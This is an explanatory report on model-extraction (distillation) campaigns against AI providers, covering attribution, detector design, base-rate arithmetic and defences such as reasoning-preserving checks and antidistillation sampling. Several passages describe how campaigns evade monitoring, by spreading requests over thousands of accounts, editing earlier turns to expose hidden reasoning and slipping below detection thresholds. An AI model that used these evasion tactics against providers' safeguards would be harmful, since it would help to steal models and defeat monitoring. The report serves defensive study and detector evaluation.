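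Providers can learn more by comparing records, because a campaign spread over four companies may look small to each. The agencies therefore recommend sharing addresses, query volumes and timing patterns. But this puts evaluators at particular risk of being mistaken for extractors. An organisation that tests every new model will send the same difficult questions to every provider, often in the same week and from new accounts. In the combined records, that would look like a coordinated campaign aimed at the most valuable abilities. Evaluators could reduce the risk by registering their accounts and test dates with providers in advance, although a provider that knows which requests are tests could treat them differently.

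### How providers named the companies

To show that a particular company carried out extraction, a provider needs evidence that one operator controlled the accounts, that the operator worked for the company, and that the company trained a model on the outputs. Shared payments and repeated coincidences in timing can establish common control. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. This also points to common control, because unrelated customers wouldn't all have moved to the same replacement.

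Anthropic connected the February campaigns to companies using IP addresses, metadata and information about the operators' infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. Anthropic traced metadata to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. This could be strong evidence, but Anthropic describes the matches without showing them. A match with an unusual name and a known project would be far more convincing than a match with a common name. Even a perfect match identifies only a person, who might be working without the company's approval. Unapproved work could plausibly explain a few thousand requests but not 151 million, because someone had to pay for them.

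Shared accounts make it less certain which company is behind a campaign. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three used the same intermediaries. Anthropic therefore has to attribute individual requests as well as accounts, but it doesn't explain how it divided the shared traffic.

Traffic records rarely show what a company did with the outputs. Anthropic says that Alibaba used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 but doesn't say how it knows. It may have had unusually good evidence, because some of the companies used Claude to build their training systems. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. An engineer who asks Claude to fix such software has to send it the code, which may identify the data, the student model and the purpose.

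OpenAI was more cautious about who was responsible. It said that people associated with Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity and that it didn't know whether all the operators belonged together. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the attempts succeeded. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the campaign the core cluster made up.

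The agencies' lists of extracted models need independent support. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic names only the Opus models in its own description of Moonshot's campaign. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic disabled public access to Fable for a time after US restrictions in mid-June. This left less time to collect Fable's text before Kimi K3 appeared in July. The agencies may have information that Anthropic did not publish, but their list for DeepSeek includes models that came out too late to have been used to train the original R1.

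### MiniMax's switch within 24 hours

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. During the campaign, Anthropic released a new model. Within 24 hours, nearly half of the traffic it attributed to MiniMax had moved to the new model.

The switch is evidence of common control, because thousands of independent customers would normally change at different times. It is also some evidence that the purpose was to collect training data. A business with a working product will usually test a new model before switching, since prompts written for the old one may fail. A company that collects training data has no product to break, and it wastes money on every request to a teacher it no longer wants. Moving only half of the traffic would also have let MiniMax compare the two models as teachers, though Anthropic doesn't suggest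 this.

Ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models. If the maker of a coding assistant changes its default model on release day, many of its users' requests will move within hours. An evaluator, like a rival, will send a burst of tests to the new model to find out what it can do. A rapid switch is strong evidence of extraction only if few of Anthropic's other large customers moved as quickly, and Anthropic has not published how many did.

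The switch also doesn't show that MiniMax ran the campaign. Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure to identify MiniMax, then checked the timing of the campaign against the company's public product plans. A match between the abilities extracted in one month and those announced in the next would support the accusation only weakly, because most AI companies were working on coding and tool use at the time. The metadata therefore remains the main evidence, and outsiders can't examine it.

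SecureWorld reports that the US agencies also mention a switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which they take as a sign that MiniMax was watching for releases and had its systems ready. The agencies appear to be describing the same event as Anthropic. If so, their advisory supports Anthropic's interpretation but isn't a separate observation of the switch.

### Denials and the missing data

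China's foreign ministry responded to the advisory the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China's AI development results from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and called for more cooperation between countries (Associated Press, 2026). In the statement that CSET translated, the Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusations. Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

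These answers don't address most of the accusations. Mao spoke about China's AI industry as a whole and not about particular accounts or requests. Moonshot's denial is more specific, but a company could truthfully say that its model wasn't created by distillation and still have used another model's outputs for part of the training. A convincing rebuttal would explain who sent the requests, or show where the training data for the disputed abilities came from, which Moonshot could do without seeing Anthropic's records.

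The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Its February post argues that extraction strengthens the case for those limits. It sent its letter about Alibaba to the leaders of the Senate banking committee the day before the committee began a hearing on AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that US AI companies themselves face lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work in training. The lawsuits may weaken the companies' moral position, but they have no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

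Several facts make it unlikely that the providers invented the campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, keep separate records and both named DeepSeek and Moonshot. Admitting that outsiders got past their defences is also embarrassing for them. In August, outside researchers reported weaknesses that exposed hidden reasoning at several providers, and OpenAI confirmed the ones in its own systems. The providers' findings aren't fully independent, however, because they exchange information about suspected operators. If one of them wrongly linked a server to Moonshot and shared its address, the others could repeat the mistake.

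The claims about the Chinese government have the least support. The agencies say the government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld observes that they present no direct evidence that it directed or coordinated them. According to Kundu, Anthropic went further in its letter and alleged that the government was complicit. Companies could have run all of the reported campaigns for commercial reasons alone.

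Providers have also published little about their detection errors. Xataka reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. The extraction campaigns Anthropic has described involve tens of thousands of accounts, and it hasn't said how many customers it wrongly suspected of extraction. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures reduced data collection by about 90–99%, but this estimate can't include campaigns it never detected.

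Providers have good reasons not to publish the raw records, which contain customers' private data. A complete list of signals would also show operators what to change to avoid detection. An outside auditor could examine the records in confidence. The auditor would take a random sample of accounts banned for extraction, along with some that the provider had investigated and cleared, and judge each one without knowing the provider's decision. The error rates could then be published without revealing any customer's requests.

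## Building a detector and setting its threshold

To check millions of requests for signs of extraction, a provider needs a detector that turns those signs into a score, and a threshold above which the provider acts. Setting the threshold is harder than building the detector because nearly all requests are innocent, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than there are cases of extraction.

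### PRADA

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes an early detector for protecting image classifiers. People who copied such models at the time typically sent a few real images and then many versions of them, each altered by a controlled amount. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to roughly follow a normal distribution, and the controlled changes to produce many distances of nearly the same size.

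PRADA examines each customer separately. It compares each new image with a selection of the customer's earlier images that the model put in the same class, and records the distance to the most similar one. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the extreme ones and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic for the rest, which is close to 1 for a normal distribution and lower for other shapes. It raises an alarm if the statistic is below the threshold.

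With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms for a model that reads handwritten digits. It caught two of the three attacks within 130 images and the third after 5,560. Choosing a threshold was harder for a traffic-sign model. At 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. At 0.94, it caught all four but raised many false alarms on a simulated car that sent a series of pictures of each sign as it drove closer. The right threshold depends on how legitimate customers use the model, and this also applies to language models.

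Later papers have found weaknesses in the test. *D-ADD* (2025) found that it misses copying done with natural images from other collections. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied it to text, where it did no better than chance, flagging 51.6% of innocent customers and 49.0% of those carrying out extraction.

### Comparing batches of requests

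Liu and colleagues' own detector judges a whole batch of requests, which can come from one account or from many. It works in five steps:

1. An encoder turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. The detector collects a batch of 1,500 incoming requests and draws 20 batches of the same size from past traffic that the provider believes to be innocent.
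3. It measures the discrepancy between the incoming batch and each of the 20 innocent ones, and averages the results.
4. To set the threshold, the provider has already compared 1,000 pairs of innocent batches with each other and taken the 95th percentile of those discrepancies.
5. If the incoming batch's average is above the threshold, the detector flags the batch.

The discrepancy is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), in its squared form:

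MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different requests in the incoming batch, y and y′ are two different requests in the innocent one, and k is the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If pairs of innocent requests have an average similarity of 0.40, then for an innocent incoming batch all three averages are about 0.40 and the discrepancy is about zero. Extraction requests may resemble each other more (0.55, for example) and resemble innocent requests slightly less (0.38), which gives a discrepancy of 0.55 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.19.

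Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of extraction requests with ordinary ones. The extraction requests were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts built from a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The ordinary requests included medical questions from WildChat (a public collection of real chatbot conversations), film reviews and news. The table gives the percentage of batches that this detector and two others flagged. The Mahalanobis detector scores each request by its distance from the centre of ordinary traffic and averages the scores.

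| Extraction requests in the batch | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA, adapted to batches of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 59.0 | 70.5 | 18.9 |
| 10% | 93.7 | 83.2 | 25.4 |
| 25% | 100.0 | 91.9 | 58.2 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 99.0 | 66.3 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.8 |

The detection rate falls steeply when the extraction share is below 10%, because the expected discrepancy shrinks with the square of the share. At 5% it is 1/400 of its full value, so the 0.19 in the example becomes about 0.0005. Larger batches help because chance differences between innocent batches shrink in proportion to batch size, so detecting half the extraction share requires about four times as many requests. On five of the pairings, a 5% share was detected only 1.2% of the time with batches of 100 requests, compared with 74.4% with batches of 1,500. Detection also depends on the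 subject. In the main test, the detection rate at a 5% share ranged from 4% to 100% across the 14 pairings.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of innocent batches, yet the detector flagged only 0.3%. This is because the averaging in step 3 reduces chance variation in the incoming batch's score, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. With one reference batch instead of 20, the false-positive rate was 5.3%.

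The low rate also reflects an easy test. Liu and colleagues drew their innocent batches at random from the collection they used for calibration, so every batch had a similar mix of material. Real traffic changes from week to week, and real customers specialise. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested an MMD detector on weekly traffic from WildChat, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks. The detector gave false alarms in 11.6% of weeks and caught a simulated campaign of generated mathematics problems in only 60%.

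The reference traffic must also be free of extraction requests. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of it with extraction requests, detection at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they replaced 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean batches because they no longer resembled the reference. A provider should therefore keep an older, carefully checked reference set alongside the current one and investigate if the two give different results.

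### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 100 of a million requests are extraction, and that a detector catches 90% of these and flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (s × d) / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of requests that are extraction, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The same detector looks much better where extraction is more common:

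| Extraction requests per million | Caught | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

No provider has published its own share. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of requests are malicious in some way, and the first row of the table is at the bottom of that range.

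A higher threshold is usually worth the missed requests. If it lowers the detection rate to 60% but the false-positive rate to 0.005%, the first row becomes 60 correct flags and 50 false ones, so more than half of the flags are correct. The provider misses another 30 requests, which hardly matters because anyone collecting training data sends many more.

### Counting flags by account

For the same reason, judging accounts works better than judging single requests. The detector described earlier catches 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. Over 1,000 requests, it would flag an innocent account about once on average, and an account with 300 extraction requests about 270 times. If the errors were independent, an innocent account would have only about a 1 in 9 million chance of reaching ten flags, so a threshold of ten would separate the two almost perfectly.

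But the detector's errors on one customer's requests are not independent, because the customer sends similar requests all day. If the detector wrongly flags one request from a company that tests mathematics software, it will probably wrongly flag the next. Suppose that 1 in 500 innocent accounts does this kind of work and has half its requests flagged, while the other innocent accounts have none flagged. The average false-positive rate is still 0.1%. But among a million innocent accounts, 2,000 receive about 500 flags each, more than the account with 300 extraction requests. Collecting more requests from these accounts adds more false flags, which makes the mistake look more certain.

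Khilar found this problem with teams that evaluate models. In simulations, an innocent team ran the GSM8K mathematics questions through a chatbot from ten accounts. Khilar's most reliable detector flagged both this team and a campaign collecting mathematics solutions in every week tested. When the team used three accounts, the detector flagged it in 34% of weeks.

Improving the method cannot fully remove this difficulty. Khilar proves that if innocent groups behave exactly like a campaign in a share g of weeks, a detector that raises false alarms in at most a share f of weeks can catch the campaign at most f / g of the time. With g at 10% and f at 1%, it catches at most one campaign in ten. To do better, the provider needs information that distinguishes innocent groups from campaigns, such as who the customer is.

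The provider should therefore measure false positives by account, or by organisation if one customer has several accounts, and set the threshold according to how many cases its staff can review. A provider with a million active accounts and time to review 200 a week can flag at most 0.02% of innocent accounts each week. Finding that threshold requires data from tens of thousands of innocent accounts. The 1,000 comparisons that Liu and colleagues used are enough to estimate a 95th percentile but far too few for a 99.98th.

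### Linking accounts

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. That is less than half of one batch for Liu and colleagues' detector. So few requests might be enough for a detector that caught 90% of extraction requests, but many such requests look ordinary. Suppose a more realistic detector catches only 0.5% of them and flags 0.1% of innocent requests. Over 670 requests, a campaign account would get 3.4 flags on average and an innocent account 0.7. A threshold of four flags would miss more than half of the campaign's accounts and flag about 5,000 of every million innocent ones.

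If the provider can link 100 of the campaign's accounts, it can judge their 67,000 requests together. It can expect 335 flags from them, compared with 67 from 100 innocent accounts. That difference is far too large to be chance, though a large company that evaluates models could also produce that many flags.

Linking accounts has its own base-rate problem, because there are so many pairs. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing some detail, such as a network address range. Among a million accounts, each would share it with about 1,000 strangers. If the provider requires two independent matches, each equally unlikely, that number falls to about one, and with three it falls to about 0.001. The matches must be independent, however. Colleagues in one office share both an address and a payment card, so for them the second match adds almost no information.

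False links also multiply if a provider joins every account to its neighbours' neighbours. One campaign account on a popular privacy service could connect the campaign to thousands of ordinary customers. It is safer to start from a few accounts with strong evidence against them and add another account only if it matches several of these.

Such a starting group can be useful, as Khilar's experiments show. When one of the detectors raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. In a separate experiment, Khilar supplied 30% of the accounts and searched for others whose subjects shifted in the same direction. This recovered 96–100% of the campaign, though Khilar gave the search the number of accounts to find and used the correct answers to choose its threshold.

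Searching by content without a starting group works much worse at a large provider's scale. In most of Khilar's tests, campaign accounts made up 14–50% of those monitored. At 2.5% or below, no detector both kept false alarms near the target and caught campaigns reliably. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%.

A detector can use request timing to extend a starting group of accounts without reading any text. A program that sends requests through many accounts usually waits for an answer on one account before sending its next request through another. Over hundreds of answers, these accounts visibly take turns, unlike independent users. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) started with 20% of a campaign's accounts and ranked the other accounts on a test server by how well their timing fitted the starting group's. After 20 minutes,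 the chance that a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one was 64% to 98%, depending on the campaign's software.

Even at 95%, with about 700 unrelated accounts on the server, the average campaign account would have 35 of them ranked above it. This ranking is good enough to decide which accounts to investigate first, but not which to ban. Timing can show that accounts share software, but not what the software is for. Khilar also included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the method linked those accounts perfectly.

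### A cheap filter and a costlier one

Analyzing every request carefully would take too much compute, so a provider can screen in two stages. A lightweight filter checks all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier. Anthropic built such a system against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety measures. Its filter reuses calculations the model already makes while writing a response. The classifier then examines the request and the response together.

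Many false positives are acceptable in the filter, because a flag leads only to a closer look. In a month of real traffic, the complete system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's earlier single-stage system. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic now also uses a two-stage classifier against extraction and puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%.

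The next table shows the earlier example with two stages and invented error rates. The filter catches 95% of extraction and flags 2% of innocent requests. The second stage catches 95% of the extraction requests and flags 0.5% of the innocent requests that reach it.

| | Extraction requests | Innocent requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| After the filter | 95 | 20,000 |
| After the second stage | 90 | 100 |

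About 47% of the final flags are correct, compared with 8% for the single detector, and the detection rate is still 90%. If the second stage costs 50 times as much per request as the filter, running both costs about 4% as much as running the second stage on all traffic.

The gain depends on the second stage using different evidence from the filter. An innocent request that the filter flags may well look like extraction to another classifier too. If the second stage flags 5% of the innocent requests it receives instead of 0.5%, there are 1,000 false flags again and the gain is lost. A second stage for extraction should therefore add evidence that the filter doesn't use, such as the account's history or its links to other accounts. For the cases that remain, a human reviewer can look up the customer's business or ask the customer directly.

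Anything the filter misses never reaches the second stage. To estimate how much it misses, the provider should also send a small random sample of unflagged requests to the second stage.

### Sharing indicators between providers

A campaign spread over several providers may look small to each, so some of them already share information. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about extraction. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while the other two and the Forum declined to comment. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in June that all six members, which also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about threats.

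Sharing information between providers helps mainly by raising the base rate of extraction among the accounts a detector checks. Suppose one provider shares the network addresses used in an extraction campaign, and a second provider finds that 1,000 of its own accounts used them. If 100 of those accounts belong to the campaign, the base rate is 1 in 10 instead of perhaps 1 in 10,000. A detector that catches 90% of campaign accounts and flags 1% of innocent ones would then flag 90 campaign accounts and 9 innocent ones. The same detector would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts if the provider ran it on a million accounts without this information.

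Privacy limits what providers can exchange. A network address or payment detail may identify a person, and a prompt may contain a company's source code or a patient's history. Replacing each address with a hash (a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input) offers little protection, because the older internet format has only about 4.3 billion addresses and a recipient could hash them all to find the match. It is safer to share only a few details, only about accounts with strong evidence against them, and to delete those details after a fixed time. Meserole also recommends that channels focus on information recipients can act on, because large volumes of data can hide the important signals.

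Competition law also limits what providers can share. A list of heavy customers and their request volumes would show rivals who buys what, and a customer refused by several providers at once might accuse them of a boycott. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. AI companies already face accusations of illegal coordination. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit, filed in September and unrelated to extraction, that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. But the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. A cautious arrangement would let providers share evidence about accounts while each decides for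 itself what to do about a customer.

The leading developers can't see all the relevant traffic even when they cooperate. If a customer reaches a model through a cloud platform, the platform may hold the account and payment records that would link the requests. The Tribune reports that Anthropic wants these platforms to cooperate too. When a reseller provides access, it may be the only party that knows who its customers are.

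### Testing the detector

A provider should test a detector on traffic from a later period than the data used to build it. Khilar first set thresholds on early weeks and left them unchanged, and they raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. Recalibrating on whole past weeks worked better. Khilar then froze the entire method and ran it once on 17 later weeks, where the best detector's false-alarm rate was 1.9%, about twice the target.

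The test also needs enough independent cases. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 / n (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 innocent accounts with no false alarms. Splitting the same data into more batches doesn't help. Khilar points out that 960 batches without a false alarm, all from the same 24 weeks, show only that the rate is below about 12%, because batches from the same week resemble each other.

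An average over all customers can hide serious errors among those who use the model most. The test should include many heavy legitimate users and report a separate false-positive rate for each group, such as evaluators, tutoring services, makers of coding assistants, and companies that label data. If only 1 account in 1,000 belongs to an evaluator, the overall rate can be 0.1% even when the rate among evaluators is 30%. Staff can measure the detection rate by running their own extraction campaigns against the service, though real campaigns may behave differently.

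Past decisions are a poor standard for judging a detector. Lee trained a detector on simulated traffic, where the true label of every session was known, and scored its flags on a combined measure of correctness and completeness, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the delayed and partly mistaken labels that a safety team would have. The size of that gap depends on the simulation, but any detector that finds a campaign investigators missed will appear to make mistakes. A blind review, such as one by an outside auditor, would give better labels, provided that the sample includes accounts that nobody has flagged.

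Appeals can reveal mistakes that reviewers miss, because the customer can explain what the requests were for. Liu and colleagues recommend a clear way to appeal, along with human review before any enforcement. But successful appeals give only a rough lower limit on the number of errors. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 appeal and 40 win. At least 4% of the bans were probably wrong, but many innocent customers may have moved to a competitor instead of appealing. If reviewers also check 200 randomly chosen bans and find 20 mistakes, the estimate is 10%, give or take about 4 points. Each confirmed mistake should go into the next calibration set, so the detector is less likely to flag the same kind of customer again.

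## Limiting what suspected extraction yields

When a detector flags an account, any response the provider chooses will sometimes affect an innocent customer. The table lists the main responses by how much such a customer loses, from least to most.

| Response | Who is affected | What an innocent customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | New or flagged accounts | Some time, or access if the right documents are missing |
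| Usage cap | Flagged accounts or everyone | Speed, mainly for heavy users |
| Limit on editing earlier context | Developers who build on the API | Engineering time and sometimes extra tokens |
| Withheld or summarised reasoning | Usually everyone | A way to check how the model reached its answer |
| Ban | Flagged accounts | The whole service until an appeal succeeds |
| Altered outputs | Flagged accounts or everyone | Readable or correct answers, perhaps without knowing it |

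The order changes if the provider adds up the losses of all its customers. A ban harms the banned customer far more than getting a summary instead of the full reasoning would, but the summary affects everyone who uses the model.

### Checks, caps and bans

An identity check makes each account more expensive to open. An honest customer passes it once, but the operators of an extraction campaign have to pass it thousands of times. If a check added $10 to the cost of each fraudulent account, the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would have cost $240,000 more. Anthropic said then that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which operators most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and new companies may have few documents, so they need another way to pass, such as a letter from a university.

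A cap on each account does little against a campaign whose average account is no busier than an ordinary user's. A shared cap on linked accounts is more useful. For example, 100 accounts could share a limit of 10,000 requests a day. A legitimate company that needs more can explain why, which gives reviewers new information. A ban stops one account, but the operator may open another. The advantage of a ban over subtler responses is that the customer knows about it and can appeal.

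### Preserved thinking

Claude models reason before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software later sends the blocks back with the earlier messages so that the model can use its previous reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether each block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that produced it, and returns an error if anything differs. Anthropic introduced this check because extraction campaigns commonly alter earlier turns to get at the hidden reasoning.

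The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of abuse among new accounts. This exempts established customers on those four models, but an honest company that opened its account in September has to comply from the start.

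The burden falls on developers whose software edits conversations for ordinary reasons. Suppose a coding agent reads a 2,000-line file early in a session, and forty messages later the software deletes the file's text to save money. Every thinking block written in between now has a different history, so the next request fails. Software that inserts reminders into earlier turns or changes the available tools can fail the same way. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits, including two functions still in beta, one that summarises older turns and one that changes the tools without altering earlier messages. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything.

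A developer who can't adapt the software immediately can have the API drop the affected blocks. The request then succeeds, but the model answers without that part of its earlier reasoning. This can significantly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. Anthropic doesn't say on the help page whether customers also pay for requests that the check rejects. If a provider does charge for blocked requests, an innocent customer loses money as well as time to a false alarm, and the provider should refund the charge after any successful appeal.

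On four of the models, Anthropic also restricts each thinking block to the account that created it and any linked accounts. The restriction protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for an operator to keep using collected transcripts after a ban. An innocent customer who moves a session to an unlinked account gets no error, but the next response may be slower and use more tokens.

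### What Anthropic's October figures measure

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its safeguards reduce the number of reasoning tokens extracted by 90–99%, along with a false-positive rate of under 0.1%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to extraction, and described the safeguards as roughly as robust as those that keep Claude from helping to build bioweapons.

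Undetected campaigns could make the true reduction much smaller. For example, if the text collected by campaigns Anthropic can detect fell by 99%, from 90 units to 0.9, while the text collected by campaigns it can't detect rose from 10 units to 30, Anthropic would measure a hundredfold reduction even though the total had fallen by only 69%. Anthropic also can't tell from its records how much text companies now take from other providers' models.

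The estimate also leaves out answers, grades and records of tool use, which a student can learn from too. A student's ability also doesn't fall in proportion to its training data. If a campaign had collected 100 billion tokens before the safeguards, even a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 billion, many times the roughly 60 million that Yang and colleagues' student needed to learn mathematics from R1. To find out how much the safeguards hinder a rival, Anthropic would have to train its own students on the kind of text that still gets through.

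### DistillGuard and the removal of reasoning

Because reasoning traces teach a student so much, leading providers show customers summaries instead. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested a more drastic version of this and eight other defences. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 requests in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang applied each defence to the same answers and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each result. The table shows four of the nine defences, with scores in per cent. The teacher's score measures the answers a customer would get with the defence switched on.

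| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Strongest rewording by another model | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of requests | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Responses cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that seriously hurt the student's performance, and it did so only in mathematics. Code contains much of its own reasoning, which may be why nothing in the table hurt programming performance. With 500 mathematics problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

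The teacher's fall to 12.6% is suspicious. If software removes the working after the model has finished, a correct final answer should still be correct. The removal probably also damaged many of the answers, in which case the student's result overstates what hiding the reasoning achieves. Jiang had also switched off the teacher's separate thinking mode, so the defence deleted the worked solution that a customer would normally see. Commercial providers hide the private reasoning and still return an explanation, which should harm both the customer and the student much less.

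The student trained without reasoning did worse than the same model before any training, so a rival would not use such data for mathematics. Jiang's main results don't include the model's score before training, so readers can't tell how much the student learned from the undefended answers, and therefore how much learning a defence could have prevented.

Rewording can limit a student's learning more when it is designed to harm the student. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that traces rewritten for this purpose reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to about 10%, close to random guessing. Jiang's rewording model was told only to keep the answer correct, which also preserved most of what the student could learn.

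### Antidistillation sampling

Output perturbation changes a model's responses so that they teach a student less while still serving ordinary users. The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It makes a copy of the stand-in and changes the copy's parameters slightly, in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task such as school mathematics. For each possible next token v, the software compares the two versions:

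Δ(v) = [ln p(v; worsened copy) − ln p(v; stand-in)] / ε

Here ε is the size of the change. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token should push a student towards the worsened state. The provider therefore makes such tokens more likely in the teacher's text:

new probability of v is proportional to exp( ln q(v) / T + λ × Δ(v) )

where q(v) is the teacher's own probability, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher writes as usual. In the example of the cat, the teacher gave "mat" 0.70, "sofa" 0.20 and "moon" 0.10. Suppose T is 1 and λ × Δ comes to −0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three tokens. The new probabilities are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.19. "Mat" is still the likeliest word, but the teacher writes "moon" almost twice as often.

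Savani and colleagues used a 7B teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the stand-in and a 3B Llama model as the student. On GSM8K, the teacher could still solve 70% of the problems when training on its text left the student worse than it had been without distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes the text more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. The protection also worked even though the student came from a different model family than the stand-in.

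Even so, it would be hard to persuade providers to accept the loss of accuracy. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, think that even a relative loss of 10% would probably be too much. Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. At the 70% setting, one solution to a problem about a painter's income began with stray words such as "fiber" and a statement that the model couldn't help with sales calculations, before giving the right answer. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found other cases in which the answer was correct but the reasoning was incoherent or switched language. Such responses would be useless to a customer who wants to check the working.

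The method is also slow, because the stand-in and its copy must run for every token. Dao and colleagues avoid this by training a small add-on to the teacher in advance, with a setting that controls how strongly it changes the text. They report that accuracy and fluency barely change.

### Sharing randomness between accounts

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, leave the teacher's probabilities alone and control the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. The method has three steps:

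1. The provider sorts each request into a group of requests with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many requests in that group the account has already made.
3. It derives the random numbers from the group and the count, using a secret key.

Two accounts asking about the same problem for the first time therefore get the same random numbers, and usually similar answers. If an account asks again, the new answer uses new random numbers. A customer with one account gets answers with exactly the usual probabilities, while a campaign with many accounts collects near-duplicates.

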